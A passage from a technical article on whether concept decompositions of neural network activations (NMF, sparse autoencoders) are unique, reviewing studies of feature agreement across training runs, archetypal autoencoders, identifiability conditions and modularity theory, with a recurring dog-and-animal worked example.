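| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | Yes |
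| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 2 | No |

The average similarity never falls below 0.90 because two of the three parts are always correct, so the problem is visible only in the scores for individual parts.

At ε = 1, every part passes the count of zeros. The inputs "Dog", "Wheel" and "Dog and wheel" all lack the fitted animal part and include two independent points. These zeros appeared because the dog vector absorbed the animal vector, so checking only the weights would lead to the mistaken conclusion that the facet condition holds. Checking the part vectors reveals the error, because the only neuron in the animal part is now also in the dog part.

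One more input can make the factorisation unique. Suppose a toy on wheels activates the dog pattern but not the animal pattern, giving (0, 1, 1). Two independent inputs now lack "animal", so the planted parts are separable and only ε = 0 fits. If we draw six times with replacement from these six inputs, about a third of the resulting samples will leave out the toy, and in those samples the dog vector can vary again. Resampling would therefore show that our dog vector depends on a single input.

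The exact theorem requires some weights to be zero, but a small non-zero weight changes the result only slightly here. If the toy contained 0.1 of the animal pattern, ε could be at most 0.1, and the dog vector's similarity to the planted one would be at least 0.995. But we need to check that the inputs with near-zero weights are clearly independent, unlike the six images on the sides of a triangle at α = 0.99.

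| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of planted parts | That a method fails on data of a given kind | That real activations are of that kind |
| Many starts | That the answer is ambiguous, if different parts fit equally well | That the answer is unique, since the program may favour one of several answers |
| Resampling | Which parts depend on a few inputs | Whether a stable part is correct |
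| Counting near-zero weights | Which parts of this fit fail the facet condition | Whether the zeros come from the data or from the method |

If two runs find different parts and one has a clearly higher error, that run may have stopped at a poor solution. If both fit equally well, the data and the criterion don't distinguish between the two sets of parts. Even if a factorisation passes every check, the uniqueness result applies only to the approximation UV.

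### Agreement between training runs

The best evidence on training from different random starts comes from sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had about 32,000 features and were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, differing only in their random starting values.

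A sparse autoencoder has two vectors for each feature, one that detects it and one that rebuilds it. Paulo and Belrose compared two training runs and counted a feature as shared if both of its vectors matched the same feature in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. Among nine runs, about 35% of a run's features had no counterpart in any other run. Two runs of an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

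These figures may still overstate the agreement. A threshold of 0.7 would treat the dog vectors (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) as the same, since their similarity is 0.71. But the result depends on the type of autoencoder. Earlier studies on GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features were shared between runs. Their autoencoders had fewer features and used a penalty on the total weight instead of a fixed number of active features. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that kind of penalty.

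Features that were easy to describe could still be missing from another run. One feature detected abbreviated country names in the citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A description of this feature predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. But the feature's closest match in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. We therefore cannot take a clear description as evidence that a part is unique.

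Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the many local optima of the training objective. This explains how two runs can reach different solutions, but the best solution could still be unique. They found no evidence of absorption, although they caution that their measure was designed for other layers. They also doubt that absorption is the main cause, because longer training tends to increase absorption, yet it increased the overlap between runs.

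*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., October 2026) compared autoencoders trained on part of the data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features had a strict match in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens and closer still at 50 million, so an autoencoder can reconstruct nearly as well as the reference even when most of its features are different.

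More data did not reliably reduce absorption, and autoencoders trained on less data often had better absorption scores than the reference. We would expect this if nesting is the cause, because adding more inputs in which every dog is an animal does not remove the nesting.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two runs with different amounts of data will agree in the limit if four conditions hold:

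- Both runs have the same underlying objective.
- The average loss on the sample approaches the true average loss, uniformly over all possible autoencoders.
- Training gets close to the best solution for its sample.
- All the best solutions for the full population have the same features, apart from their order, and are clearly separated from the alternatives.

The last condition is uniqueness itself, so the theorem cannot establish it. If large runs keep disagreeing, at least one condition must be false, but we can't tell which from the disagreement.

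Some evidence points to non-uniqueness. In a study by Gerasimov and colleagues, as summarised by Ghosh and colleagues, the features that changed between runs contributed little to reconstruction and clustered in low-dimensional spaces that recurred across runs. We would see this if the data determined a space but allowed several choices of vectors within it, just as different matrices Q give different factors in NMF.

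### Stable parts can still be wrong

If repeated runs disagree, adding a constraint can make them agree. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires every part vector of a sparse autoencoder to be a weighted average of data points. For large data sets, it uses weighted averages of 32,000 cluster centres instead. A relaxed version lets each part move a short distance away from its average.

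The tests used 2,000 parts and activations from DINOv2, an image model. Stability is the average cosine similarity between matched parts from different runs. Fit is the percentage of variation in the activations that the reconstruction accounts for. The last column gives the similarity of the two most similar parts within one run.

| Method | Fit | Stability | Most similar pair of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
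| Sparse autoencoder with a fixed number of active parts | 89.5 | 0.542 | 0.728 |
| Sparse autoencoder with a penalty on total weight | 83.9 | 0.710 | 0.838 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4 | 0.925 | 0.999 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5 | 0.933 | 0.999 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3 | 0.927 | 0.973 |

Convex NMF also builds its parts from averages of data points. Plain NMF is missing because these activations can be negative.

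The high stability of semi-NMF is surprising because semi-NMF on its own never has a unique answer. The version in this test also had a penalty on the weights, which favours narrow cones. But the last column suggests another explanation. Semi-NMF produced some almost identical parts, and another measure showed that its 2,000 parts were concentrated in few directions. When many parts are alike, each one is more likely to have a good match in another run.

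Some of the archetypal autoencoder's stability may also come from how its parts are initialised. In the published pseudocode, the parts start as a fixed selection of the cluster centres, so runs with the same centres start with the same parts. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about the Gemma Scope collection. Its developers told them that every autoencoder in the collection started from the same random seed, which may explain why other researchers had found matching features in neighbouring layers.

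The constraint itself can also make runs agree on the wrong parts. In the dog example, every part must lie in the cone of the data, and the data contain no dog without an animal, so the only dog vector allowed is (1, 1, 0). All runs that fit exactly would agree on it, giving a stability of 1, but the planted vector is (0, 1, 0).

Fel and colleagues therefore also compare the parts with known directions. For each class, they find the part most similar to the direction the network's last layer uses to recognise that class. With 32,000 parts on a ResNet, the average similarity was 0.31 for the ordinary sparse autoencoder and 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal one. This comparison is better evidence than stability, since a method can't score well just by finding the same parts on every run. However, the direction used to recognise a class need not be the pattern that the class adds to the activations.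 If two classes share a pattern, the best direction for telling them apart may leave it out.

Another of their tests resembles planting. They built twelve sets of collages, with four objects such as gems in each collage, ran them through an image model, and checked whether some part's weight became large whenever a given object was present. This test doesn't cover nested concepts. If there are at least six objects, all combinations of four occur, and the objects' activations add up, then the collages without a given object span all the other objects, as the facet condition requires. The test also measures only the weights. In the dog example, the dog weights are correct for every ε, so the dog part would pass even at ε = 1.

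### Assumptions that replace zeros

We can also make assumptions about how the concepts vary or how they affect the input, instead of looking for zeros. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) studied when a method provably recovers known concepts from activations. They assume that V is square and invertible, with as many concepts as dimensions, and they allow negative entries in both factors.

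Principal component analysis recovers the concepts if their vectors are orthogonal and their weights are uncorrelated with different variances. Independent component analysis allows any linearly independent vectors, but the weights must be statistically independent and at most one may follow a normal distribution. Concepts in real images are often not statistically independent. Leemann and colleagues describe a network that misclassified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern because most jack-o'-lanterns in its training images had dark backgrounds.

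Their own method uses information that the table X doesn't contain. They calculate how each concept's weight changes with each pixel, and look for concepts that depend on separate groups of pixels. If the true concepts affect separate pixels in every image, and the network ignores all other changes, the method determines the vectors even when the concepts are correlated. The groups can differ from image to image, so the method still works when an object moves.

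In one experiment, Leemann and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of simple shapes with known properties and measured recovery on a scale from 0 to 1. Without correlations, the assumption behind independent component analysis held, and it scored 0.65 while their method scored 0.37. When the colours of the floor and background were correlated, the scores were 0.31 and 0.39. No method came close to 1. They acknowledge that most practical cases don't strictly meet their requirements.

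Separate pixels would not help with "dog" and "animal", since both depend on the same part of the picture. But correlation alone is less of a problem for NMF than for independent component analysis. Darkness and jack-o'-lanterns can occur together in 99% of the images, as long as the rest include enough independent cases without darkness and enough without jack-o'-lanterns.

### Networks that keep concepts apart

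We could also train a network so that its concepts are easier to find, instead of testing a finished one. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a language model together with a sparse autoencoder while forcing the part vectors to be orthogonal. In the dog example, this constraint would select ε = 0, because (0, 1, 0) is the only candidate orthogonal to the animal vector. But fine-tuning changes the network, so we learn about the altered version instead of the original.

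Researchers have also studied when single neurons come to represent single factors during training. In 2023, Whittington and colleagues proved that this happens in a simple network with non-negative activations and an energy penalty, provided the factors are statistically independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, replaced independence with a necessary and sufficient condition.

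As in *Convex Efficient Coding*, the network must have non-negative activations and reproduce its inputs exactly, while keeping its squared activations and connection strengths as small as possible. Its inputs are factors s₁, s₂, …, and its activations are linear functions of them plus constants.

Whether the neurons separate or mix the factors depends on the constants. Suppose two uncorrelated factors, s₁ and s₂, both range from −1 to 1 and average zero. A neuron that computes s₁ + b₁ needs b₁ = 1 to stay non-negative, and a neuron that computes s₂ + b₂ needs b₂ = 1. A single mixed neuron, s₁ + s₂ + b, needs b = −min(s₁ + s₂). In this simple case, mixing saves energy if b² is less than b₁² + b₂² = 2.

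| Lowest value of s₁ + s₂ in the data | b² for the mixed neuron | b₁² + b₂² for separate neurons | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, both factors at their lowest together | 4 | 2 | Separate |
| −1.2, the factors are never both very low | 1.44 | 2 | Mixed |

The same comparison applies to every other combination of the factors. The neurons separate the factors exactly when the smallest convex shape around the data encloses a certain ellipse. For two such factors, the ellipse is the circle of radius 1, which touches all four sides of the square of possible values. This condition resembles the sufficiently scattered condition, in which the data must surround the circle inscribed in a triangle. In one experiment, Dorrell and colleagues removed a single data point so that the shape no longer enclosed the ellipse, and the neurons went from separating the factors to mixing them.

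If the data include every combination of the factors' highest and lowest values, the condition always holds, however strongly the factors are correlated. This is a form of complete factorial sampling in which only the extremes have to occur. Dorrell and colleagues' formula for this special case requires only that every pair of factors takes all four combinations of extremes, which is not enough for three factors. In the data (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), every pair takes all four combinations. Yet four neurons that each respond to one data point need only two thirds of the activation energy of three separate neurons, with the same penalty on the connections. The optimal network therefore mixes the factors, as Dorrell and colleagues' general theorem also implies.

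When each factor has two values, factorial sampling is enough in this network, although it doesn't make NMF unique. For two limbs with two positions each, NMF could use whole images as parts instead of limb positions. The weight on each image would then have to represent a combination of positions, such as the first limb being up and the second bent, which is a product of two factors. The neurons are linear functions of the factors, so they cannot compute such products.

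Nesting is a problem here too. If "animal" and "dog" are factors with values 0 and 1, "dog" is never 1 when "animal" is 0. Suppose a third of the inputs show no animal, a third a cat and a third a dog. The inequality in Dorrell and colleagues' theorem then fails for a neuron that computes "animal" minus "dog", so the optimal network mixes the two factors. This neuron responds to cats but not to dogs, like the animal part after absorption.

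Dorrell and colleagues tested whether the result extends to nonlinear networks by training one on images with a single bright pixel. The network had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine places it occupied within that region. With a ReLU and energy penalties, different neurons represented the two factors when all combinations occurred. Removing combinations at the corners of the 9 by 9 grid caused strong mixing, but removing the diagonal did not. Correlating the factors while keeping the corners also caused less mixing than removing the corners.

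When Dorrell and colleagues removed the non-negativity and energy constraints, the neurons no longer separated the factors. They point out that ordinary networks have counterparts to two of these constraints, since a ReLU keeps activations non-negative and weight decay penalises large connection strengths. But in their theory the neurons separate the factors because of the penalty on activations, which many networks are trained without. We therefore can't assume that a ReLU network has a neuron for each concept, even if its training data contain every combination of concepts.
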